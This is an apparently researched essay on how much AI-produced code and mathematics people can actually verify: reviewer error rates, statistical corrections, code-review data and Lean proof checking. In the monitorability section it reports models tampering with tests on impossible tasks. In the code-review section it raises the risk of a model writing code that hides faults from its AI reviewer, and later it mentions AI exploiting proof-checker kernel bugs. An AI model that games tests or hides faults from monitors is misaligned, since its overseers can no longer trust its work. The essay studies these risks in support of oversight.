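Dooskin's team found a real case of this. On the 33 website experiments where the team's AI judges were unanimous, always choosing the newer design would have been 93.9% accurate. The AI judges were 75.8% accurate and missed both of the experiments that the older design had won.

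A reviewer's accuracy also depends on how many of the changes are faulty. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, the careful engineer would score 90% with the same detection and false alarm rates. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI faced this problem in *Monitoring Monitorability* when they compared AI models that misbehave at different rates. They tested monitors, which are AI systems that read another model's written reasoning or actions and predict, for example, whether it is cheating. To know whether the model had cheated, they sometimes gave it an impossible programming task. If its code passed the tests anyway, the model must have tampered with them.

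They score each monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. For a reviewer, the true positive rate is the detection rate, and the true negative rate is the fraction of sound work the reviewer passes. The careful engineer scores 0.70 × 0.95, or 0.665, whether faults are common or rare. The engineer who approves everything scores 0 × 1, or zero, and one who rejects everything also scores zero. A reviewer who tosses a coin scores 0.25. By contrast, F1, another common measure, falls sharply as misbehaviour becomes rarer, even for a monitor whose two rates are both 99%.

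Guan and colleagues score monitors of model reasoning by multiplying the share of faults caught by the share of sound work passed. This measure can be adapted to human reviewers, and the arithmetic works equally well, but the product doesn't show which kind of mistake a reviewer makes. An engineer who catches 95% of faults and passes 70% of sound work scores 0.665, the same as one who catches 70% and passes 95%. A company would usually care about the difference, so it should publish both rates alongside the product. The score is independent of how common faults are only if reviewers behave the same way when faults are rare, and people may not.

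### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Once a company knows how often its reviewers err, it can estimate how many of its real outputs are faulty. Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 70%, and wrongly flag 5% of sound work, a false alarm rate of 5%. On live work they flag 8% of outputs. This differs from the true fault rate because it includes false alarms and leaves out the faults they missed.

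If the true fault rate is *f*, reviewers should flag 70% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones:

*0.08 = 0.70 × f + 0.05 × (1 − f)*

Solving this gives *f* = (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05), or about 4.6%. For 1,000 outputs, the estimated numbers are:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| **Sound** | 906 | 48 | 954 |
| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

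Of the 920 outputs the reviewers accept, about 14 are faulty, or 1.5%. More than half of the outputs they flag are sound.

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978), to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI systems that grade other AI systems. When faults are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the reviewers' false alarm rate. If that rate were really 3%, the same 8% flag rate would imply that 7.5% of outputs are faulty. At 7% it would imply 1.6%, and at 8% it would imply none.

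*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how uncertain a corrected estimate can be. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants in a survey, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no infections to nearly twice the uncorrected figure. Most of the uncertainty came from the false alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 people known to be uninfected, one of whom had tested positive.

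The correction also requires reviewers' error rates on live work to match those measured in the test. If real faults are subtler than the planted ones and reviewers catch only half of the real ones, the true fault rate in the example is 6.7%, and 3.6% of accepted outputs are faulty, more than twice the original estimate. The correction also doesn't work for a reviewer who flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that when an AI judge reports no faults, its users can't put any limit on the true fault rate without independent human data.

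### Estimating the faults nobody found

Reviewers can estimate the number of faults without planting errors with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two engineers separately review the same large change. One finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second engineer therefore found half of the faults the first one found. If the second engineer also found half of all the faults, then 15 is half the total, and the change contains 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together the engineers found 25 different faults, so they missed an estimated 5.

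The estimate assumes that the two engineers find faults independently, so a fault that one finds is no easier for the other to find. Suppose the change also contains 10 faults that appear only when two payments arrive at the same instant, and neither engineer knows how to look for them. Their counts are still 20, 15 and 10, and the estimate is still 30, but the change contains 40 faults and they missed 15. The estimate is also too low, though less severely, when some faults are merely harder to find than others, because both engineers tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap.

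Litvak's results show a shared blind spot. The systems differed enough that combining them caught many more errors than the best one alone, but they all missed the same seven deletions. Litvak knew about those seven only because he had made them. In live work, the overlap among the systems' findings would not have revealed them.

Reviewers can also overlap too little. If one engineer looks mainly for security problems and the other for accounting mistakes, they might have only 3 faults in common, which would raise the estimated total from 30 to 100. Someone also has to confirm that the reported faults are real. If 5 of the faults reported only by the first engineer were false alarms, the original estimate would fall to about 22. When reviewers have similar training and their findings have been confirmed, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

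### When a specialist can only rule an answer out

Some work crosses so many fields that no one person can say whether it's right. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from answers that only rule something out.

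The AI chooses one of *K* possible answers to each question. The researchers pick one of the *K* answers at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is correct. Whenever the specialist says no, they check whether the AI had chosen the answer that the specialist ruled out. If *q* is the fraction of these cases in which the AI had chosen something else, then:

*estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)*

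Suppose an AI diagnoses patients from a list of four diseases, and specialists rule out one disease for each of 300 patients. In 20 cases, the AI had chosen the disease that the specialist ruled out. Each of the AI's errors is one of three wrong diagnoses, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the three. The specialists have therefore exposed about a third of the AI's errors, which implies 60 errors in all and an accuracy of 80%. The formula gives the same result, since *q* is 280 ÷ 300 and 3 × 0.933 − 2 is 0.8.

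The method assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Choosing the specialist at random ensures this, as long as the specialists are right. A hospital would break this assumption if it sent each patient to the specialist whose field seemed most likely. The AI's wrong diagnoses would often be plausible, so specialists would expose more than a third of them, and the estimate would be too low.

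A "no" also gives less information than a full answer. With four options and an accuracy of 80%, it takes 350 "no" answers to match the precision of 100 full answers. Yin and colleagues tested the method on several question sets. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, 300 ruled-out answers per run gave an average estimate of 77%, compared with 78% from the full answer key, but the standard deviation across the three runs was about 12 points. Combining ruled-out answers with some full ones gave 78%, with a standard deviation below 2 points. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, where it estimated 11% and full answers gave 19%.

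Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers in these tests from the answer keys, without specialists, so the results support the arithmetic but don't show how reliably specialists can rule out answers. Specialists' mistakes would matter a great deal, because the formula counts each correct AI answer that a specialist wrongly rules out as three errors when there are four options, and as fifteen when there are sixteen.

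The work must also have a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended tasks could take this form. For example, engineers could each say whether a bug comes from their own part of a product. Even then, the estimate applies to the AI's answers as a group. A doctor can't use it to identify which 240 of the 300 diagnoses are right, so it doesn't add those diagnoses to the verifiable share.

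### Comparing one year with the next

To find out whether the verifiable share is falling, a company has to repeat its measurements without changing what they measure. Giving reviewers the same test every year makes the results comparable, but reviewers may remember the answers, and the test contains the work of an older AI. A new test each year reflects current work, but it may happen to be easier or harder than the last one. The company could do both by repeating a small, secret set of old cases alongside a fresh sample. The old cases have to stay secret because publishing them would make them useless as a test, as Litvak says of his own benchmark.

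The verifiable share also depends on the mix of work. Suppose reviewers meet the company's standard on small bug fixes but not on large new features. If small fixes make up 80% of the AI's outputs this year and 60% next year, the share falls from 80% to 60%, even though reviewers are just as good at checking both. The company should also calculate next year's share using this year's mix. That figure would stay at 80%, so the company could tell that the drop came from giving the AI different work.

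The panel's membership should change as little as possible. When a reviewer leaves, the replacement can judge some of the departing reviewer's cases again, so that the company can see how their standards differ. Reviewers who stay will change too. They may learn to recognise an AI's usual mistakes, or lose practice because they write less code themselves.

The company also has to measure its reviewers' error rates again for each new model. Suppose reviewers flag 8% of the old model's outputs and 7% of the new one's. If they catch 70% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs for both models, the fault rate has fallen from 4.6% to 3.1%. But if the new model's faults are subtler and reviewers catch only 30% of them, with false alarms still at 5%, its fault rate is 8%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two AI judges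 graded two models' answers to biology questions and were much better at telling right from wrong for one model than for the other. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models put the worse model ahead with high confidence.

Planted errors need to stay as subtle as the real ones. If the company reuses the same errors while the AI's own faults become harder to see, the detection rate will overstate how many real faults reviewers catch. If it keeps making the errors harder until reviewers fail, the rate will fall even if the real faults are no harder to find. Ebadian and colleagues removed cases that were easy for some AI models, which makes sense for ranking models but would distort a trend. One solution is to plant copies of real faults that earlier reviewers missed and someone found later. The SPOT benchmark, which Ebadian and colleagues mention, uses real errors from papers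 that were later corrected or retracted. Even these errors are probably easier to find than the ones nobody has noticed yet.

AI ratings could give early warning that AI work is becoming harder to follow. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether the reasoning included every necessary step. The ratings fell, as they should, when the researchers garbled the reasoning or removed steps. All five models they tested scored above 95% on both measures. A high rating means only that a person could follow the reasoning, so a reviewer might still miss an error in it.

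People also tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists have found this in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, but the strength of the effect is less clear when people review code or legal briefs. *Flow-by-Flow* cites AI-written clinical summaries, of which 1.47% contained invented information and 3.45% left something out, and argues that such rates are low enough to escape attention in individual summaries. It also describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases, which neither the lawyer nor the trial judge noticed. These examples show that qualified people miss rare faults, but not that they would have caught a larger share if the faults had been common.

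If the effect applies to AI work, a test in which half the cases are faulty will overstate the share of faults reviewers catch in practice. It will also miss part of any decline over time, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of faults as the AI improves and faults become rarer, while the test stays at 50%. Matching a real fault rate of, say, 2% would take 2,500 cases to include 50 planted errors. A company could instead test its reviewers at fault rates such as 50%, 20% and 10% and see whether their detection rate drops as faults become less common.

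## How much AI-written code do people review, and what does the review catch?

Hosting sites such as GitHub record who reviewed each code change and what they wrote, so the reviewed share is easier to measure for code than for most other professional work. Bodkin and colleagues used these records to study pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit to a project, in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when no pull requests showed signs of coding agents, with October 2025 to June 2026. The projects merged, or accepted, between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter.

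### Review in open-source projects

A change counted as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks, even if that person only clicked "approve". Bodkin and colleagues put 42 high-volume accounts in a separate group. Each had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, which usually requires automation. The researchers sorted everyone else's changes by whether they showed signs of AI use, such as a note naming the AI tool. The last two columns of the table come from dividing the study's monthly totals.

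| | Reviewed by a person | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary accounts, early 2024** | 77% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
| **No detected AI use, June 2026** | 79% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| **Detected AI use, June 2026** | 71% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |
| **High-volume accounts, early 2024** | 49% | 1.84 | 228 | 0.42 |
| **High-volume accounts, June 2026** | 20% | 0.80 | 732 | 0.59 |

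People reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use throughout the period. The rate for changes with detected AI use was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But weighting each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of changes removes the gap, with both rates at 78% in June 2026. The lower rate for AI changes therefore seems to come from projects that merge a lot of AI code for the size of their teams.

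The human review rate changed much more for the high-volume accounts, falling from about half of their changes in early 2024 to less than 30% by spring 2026. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter, it fell only to about 40%, so part of the decline comes from newer projects. These accounts' share of merged changes also grew from 5% to 15%. Across all accounts, the review rate fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026, but without the high-volume accounts it was 77% at both times. Nearly all of the overall decline therefore comes from these 42 accounts, and the study didn't examine what their changes contained or whether AI wrote them.

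Comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. However, most of the fall comes from changes getting longer, as comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter. Still, longer changes need more reading. At 500 lines an hour, the upper limit recommended after the Cisco study, the average reviewed AI change would take more than an hour and a half, compared with 44 minutes for the average change in early 2024. GitHub doesn't record whether reviewers spent that time. They may also have written fewer comments because the code had fewer problems, or because more of the lines were in generated files that nobody normally reads.

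The study also undercounts AI use. About 17% of changes showed signs of it in the second quarter of 2026, but some tools leave no trace, and projects often erase the traces when they combine several edits into one. The group without detected AI use therefore includes AI-written code, which could explain why its comment rate has moved closer to the AI group's.

Other samples give very different figures. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents submitted to popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them. The paper notes that project maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment.

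### Review inside a company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company reached the target in April 2026, when it labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written. It was then producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

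The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%, while the share of all changes they approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a nearly fixed amount of reviewing effort spread over more work. The company was producing so many more changes that the number with a written human comment still rose by roughly two-thirds.

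He and colleagues found no increase in the proportion of changes that the company later reversed or had to fix. This could mean that automated review made up for the missing human review, that the silent approvals had never caught much, or that the extra faults had not yet been discovered. They call these measures coarse and warn that a stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient.

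### Faults found after the merge

Researchers can estimate how much review misses by counting later repairs. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (*Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026) tracked changes that five coding agents made to popular open-source projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. They looked for later fixes to the same files, then used human checkers and an AI judge to decide whether each fix repaired a problem the original change had introduced. Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 4.5% needed such a fix within 30 days. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

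The 4.5% leaves out faults that nobody noticed within a month, so the true fault rate is probably much higher. Some of these changes may never have had a reviewer, so the figure doesn't measure what reviewers missed. The same agent that wrote the change also submitted 70% of the fixes, but a person may have found some of those faults and asked the agent to repair them.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents, so it could find problems that nobody had reported. Most of the problems the fixes introduced were "code smells", meaning code that works but is untidy or hard to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. Some agents introduced more problems than others, mostly because they wrote more code. The differences largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the number of lines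 changed.

### What maintainers find in code that passes its tests

Maintainers' verdicts are more direct evidence of what a careful reader adds to automated tests. The best-known benchmark for coding agents, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent reads a description of each problem and changes the code to fix it. Its solution passes if it satisfies tests for the repair and doesn't break anything that worked before.

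In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that had passed the tests. Many of their objections concerned style or project standards, but some solutions broke other code or failed to solve the original problem. The maintainers caught these faults, which the tests had missed, even though METR had told them that the code passed. The changes were small (the original human solutions averaged about 17 lines), so the maintainers could read every line closely, which an engineer reviewing 3,000 lines in an hour can't do.

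Tests can also reject correct code. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. Another problem came from a change that fixed three bugs. Its description covered only one, but its tests covered all three.

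When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each problem to remove these kinds of flaws. The audit found that this review missed serious flaws in at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%.

METR's evidence on wrongly failed code looks more reassuring. The maintainers in its study reviewed solutions that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and would have accepted one for only a single problem. The two results are compatible, because a test that would reject some correct solutions may still correctly reject the one an agent submits. METR's sample is also small, so the true rate could plausibly be almost one in five.

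OpenAI at first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation after estimating in a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. Engineers judged this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 4.1%. When a company uses tests to decide what to release, weak tests that let faulty code through are more dangerous than overly strict tests that waste time.

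Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would accept an agent's work. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria cover design as well as correctness, and a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Some criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, the request may describe a bug in one part of the program when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough agent would fix both.

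Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score when the benchmark was released in October 2026. It scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. GPT-6 Astra came second, at 42.8%. A solution that passes every blocking criterion can still lose points on others, so these scores are not the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. At least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's solutions passed all the blocking criteria, and probably more did.

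Building the benchmark also exposed problems in code that people had already accepted. In 80% of the tasks, the model solution differs from the one the project originally merged, and Cognition says its checks often found subtle errors in the originals. An AI agent auditing the tasks found a security vulnerability in one project's existing code. Human review had missed these faults, so the tests and AI agents that might replace it would not need to catch every fault to do as well.

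### Automated reviewers

Most large-scale review of AI-written code now involves another AI system. OpenAI uses an AI reviewer on every change its engineers submit, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* how they decide what it should report. They consider its recall, or detection rate, and its precision, the share of its comments that are right. If the reviewer reports everything suspicious, recall rises but precision falls, and engineers start to ignore it. OpenAI therefore accepts somewhat lower recall so that engineers will read the comments.

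They express the value of a comment as:

*chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose checking a comment takes $20 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm does another $30 of harm, perhaps through a needless edit. If the suspected bug would cost $500, the comment is worth making when it has more than about a 9% chance of being right. If the bug would cost only $30, the chance has to be above about 83%. A good reviewer should therefore need much less confidence to report a severe bug than a small one.

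Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for changes written by people. Ignored comments aren't necessarily wrong. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the comments also found them hard to judge, because these engineers didn't maintain the code. Engineers who let an agent write their code may have the same difficulty, which could partly explain the lower figure for Codex.

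These percentages measure how people respond to the comments, not how many faults the reviewer missed. To estimate the share of bugs the reviewer catches, Trębacz and colleagues gave it code with bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the compute that the coding agent had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. It found fewer in Codex's code than in human code, and the gap widened when it had less compute. But an AI had already caught all of these bugs, so the test probably overstates how many of the remaining bugs the reviewer would find.

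The same underlying model writes and reviews OpenAI's code. A misunderstanding that causes a bug could also keep the model from noticing it, and a model might learn to write code that its reviewer accepts. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer makes useful findings in human and AI changes, and has not seen a serious decline. However, this comparison can't distinguish a decline caused by better code from one caused by better-hidden faults.

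Other companies report how often people act on automated comments, but their figures measure different things. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which people marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved. According to the paper, someone can close a comment, or even apply the suggested edit, without fixing the fault.

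The measure of recall in OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) has a similar problem. OpenHands, which makes coding agents, calculates what share of the review suggestions that programmers adopted came from its AI reviewer, so faults that both the AI and the human reviewers miss don't affect the result. The AI could also raise its score without finding anything new by making a suggestion before a human does, and it comments first in 85% of cases.

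*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 changes by coding agents. Projects merged 45% of those that only an AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes the difference partly to vague or unhelpful AI comments. Another likely reason is that maintainers don't spend time reviewing changes they don't want, so the changes that only an AI reviewed would have been less likely to be merged anyway.

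AI help meant to save time can also slow reviews down. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* that reviews took over 5% longer when Meta showed reviewers AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the fixes only to the code's author.

### Can tests and rollback replace reading?

Some people who build AI systems have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. He describes a future stage of AI adoption in which people "monitor by exception", stepping in only when something looks wrong.

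There is a reasonable case for working this way. A company can run automated tests, release a new version to a small share of its customers, and return to the old version within minutes if errors rise. Human reviewers also miss faults, and a staged release tests the program under real conditions, which reading the code does not. The stable rate of reversals and fixes at the company that He and colleagues studied is at least consistent with this view.

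How well a partial release works depends on how often a fault causes visible trouble. Suppose the payments company handles 200,000 payments a day and sends 1% of them, or 2,000, through the new version. A fault that double-charges one payment in 500 would cause about four double charges on the first day, with a 98% chance of at least one. A fault that double-charges one payment in 50,000 would have only a 4% chance of appearing on the first day and a 24% chance in the first week, but after the full release it would cause about four double charges a day.

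Some faults don't show up in monitoring. A security hole may cause no errors until an attacker uses it, and a mistake in a quarterly tax calculation may stay hidden until the quarter ends. Rolling back also restores only the program, so it can't recover stolen customer data.

Tests can cover some of these cases in advance, but only if someone thinks to write them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows that AI reviewers can miss bugs that break rules the code doesn't state. Its first experiment used five short functions, each with a planted textbook bug, and Claude found every bug in every run. Other experiments used bugs that break a rule of a particular profession. In one, a program scheduled aircraft maintenance only after the aircraft had reached its limits on both flight hours and flight cycles, when reaching either limit should be enough. Detection rates for these bugs ranged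 from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was. A test for the maintenance rule would have caught the bug, but whoever wrote the test would have needed to know the rule.

Tests may also be wrong, especially if an AI agent writes them along with the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 times Claude wrote code for a project made entirely by AI. In 15 of them, Claude made an error that it or someone else corrected before the work was saved to the project's history. Eight of the errors were in the tests, four were in the code, and three were failures to update the tests after a correct change. The sample is small and comes from one project, and the count includes only errors that were caught.

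Reading has a similar limit, because an engineer who doesn't know the maintenance rule won't notice that the program breaks it. But an engineer who knows the rule may spot the mistake in the code, even if nobody thought to test for it. Tests and rollback are therefore a better substitute for reading when faults appear quickly and do little lasting harm. For a change that controls who can authorise a transfer, someone who understands the rules still needs to read the code or check that the tests cover those rules. Even with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, someone still has to decide whether the specification is right.

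## What share of AI-made mathematics can be checked, and what does formal verification leave to people?

Engineers who review code have to read it or rely on tests that cover only some cases. Mathematicians can also use formal verification, with a proof assistant such as Lean. Once Lean accepts a proof, people can know that it works without reading it, but they still have to read the statement it proves.

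### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, works on files that contain definitions, statements and proofs. A simple theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so if *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, then *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is also even. In Lean, this becomes:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

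theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a number *n* as even if there is some *k* with *n* = 2*k*. The next two lines state the theorem, and everything after the first `by` is the proof. The proof calls the halves of the two numbers *a* and *b*, gives *a* + *b* as half of the sum, and uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple problems of this kind, to do the arithmetic.

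Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to the kernel, a small program that checks each one against the rules of Lean's logic. A mistake in `omega` can't make Lean accept a false theorem, because the kernel would reject the faulty steps. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

The kernel can't check whether the definitions are the right ones. If someone changed the end of the first line to `n = k`, every number would count as even. The theorem would be worthless, but the kernel would accept the same proof.

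Mathematicians therefore keep shared definitions and proofs in a library called Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines of code. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, prefers Lean to other proof assistants mainly because of Mathlib's size. Taylor adds that AI now lets mathematicians formalise their own papers without translating the arguments into Lean by hand.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

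In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this hypothesis implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's Claude model. The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many at ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would take 100 years. A hundred number theorists could divide the pages and finish in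 a year, but none of them would have read the whole argument.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. They worked through four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on the Xena blog on 12 November. Buzzard wrote the questions for anyone who wants to rely on Lean code, particularly AI-written code.

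He first asks whether the Lean statement means the same thing as the theorem in ordinary language. He gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove, like the bad definition of "even", is more dangerous.

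Alpöge's proof used a statement that was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory have vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. The statement is that wherever the zeta function is zero, the real part of the input is 1/2, unless the input is one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the input 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean assigns one because it requires a function to have a value everywhere. A reader has to know both number theory and Lean to see that this exclusion is harmless.

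Buzzard then asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean processes it without errors. Checking this requires no mathematical judgment, but it can require a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported that the code for the Riemann proof compiled. One of them, Rubinstein (2026), used an AI agent to run the checks on all 175,187 files and describes the process in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

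Code can compile and still prove something other than the theorem it seems to prove, for example because it changes a key definition. Buzzard therefore asks next whether the code proves the right statement. The community wrote a separate file that contained only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement was the same as the one Alpöge had proved.

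The remaining danger is that the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. This became a more serious worry in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding such bugs, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless asked to. As a precaution, the Lean and Mathlib communities exported the raw proof and ran it through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in all of them. The exported proof was also inert, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the checks.

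Computers therefore did the compiling, comparing and rechecking, and people only had to judge whether the statement was right. This was relatively easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is short and experts had agreed on the definitions before the proof existed.

Other theorems need much longer statements. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with its statement draws on over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Some of these describe the "sporadic" groups, which fit none of the general families, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have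 checked them carefully.

He says the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable up to a point. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But a definition that let too many groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so a proof would not reveal the mistake.

Mathematicians checked another claimed proof of the same hypothesis without Lean. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI, on the day of Alpöge's release. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. The AI-assisted search was much faster than reading the draft at ten pages a day, which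 would have taken 94 days. But if the models had found nothing, readers would still not have known that the draft was right. The Lean check gave that assurance for a proof more than 250 times as long.

### How much of OpenAI's October release has anyone checked?

The batch of results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 is a better guide to ordinary AI-made mathematics than the Riemann proof, which attracted an unusual number of checkers. The batch contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. (Torres cites a later count by Quanta Magazine of 377 results.) According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One of the papers, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, is 62 pages long, so a mathematician reading ten pages a day would need more than six days to read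 it.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the problems, about 156, came with a complete Lean proof. This is the closest available figure to a verifiable share for the release, but there are several reasons not to treat it as one.

When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The work needed to confirm this varies widely. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a major advance until Alpöge's proof. The paper's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so an expert could check it quickly.

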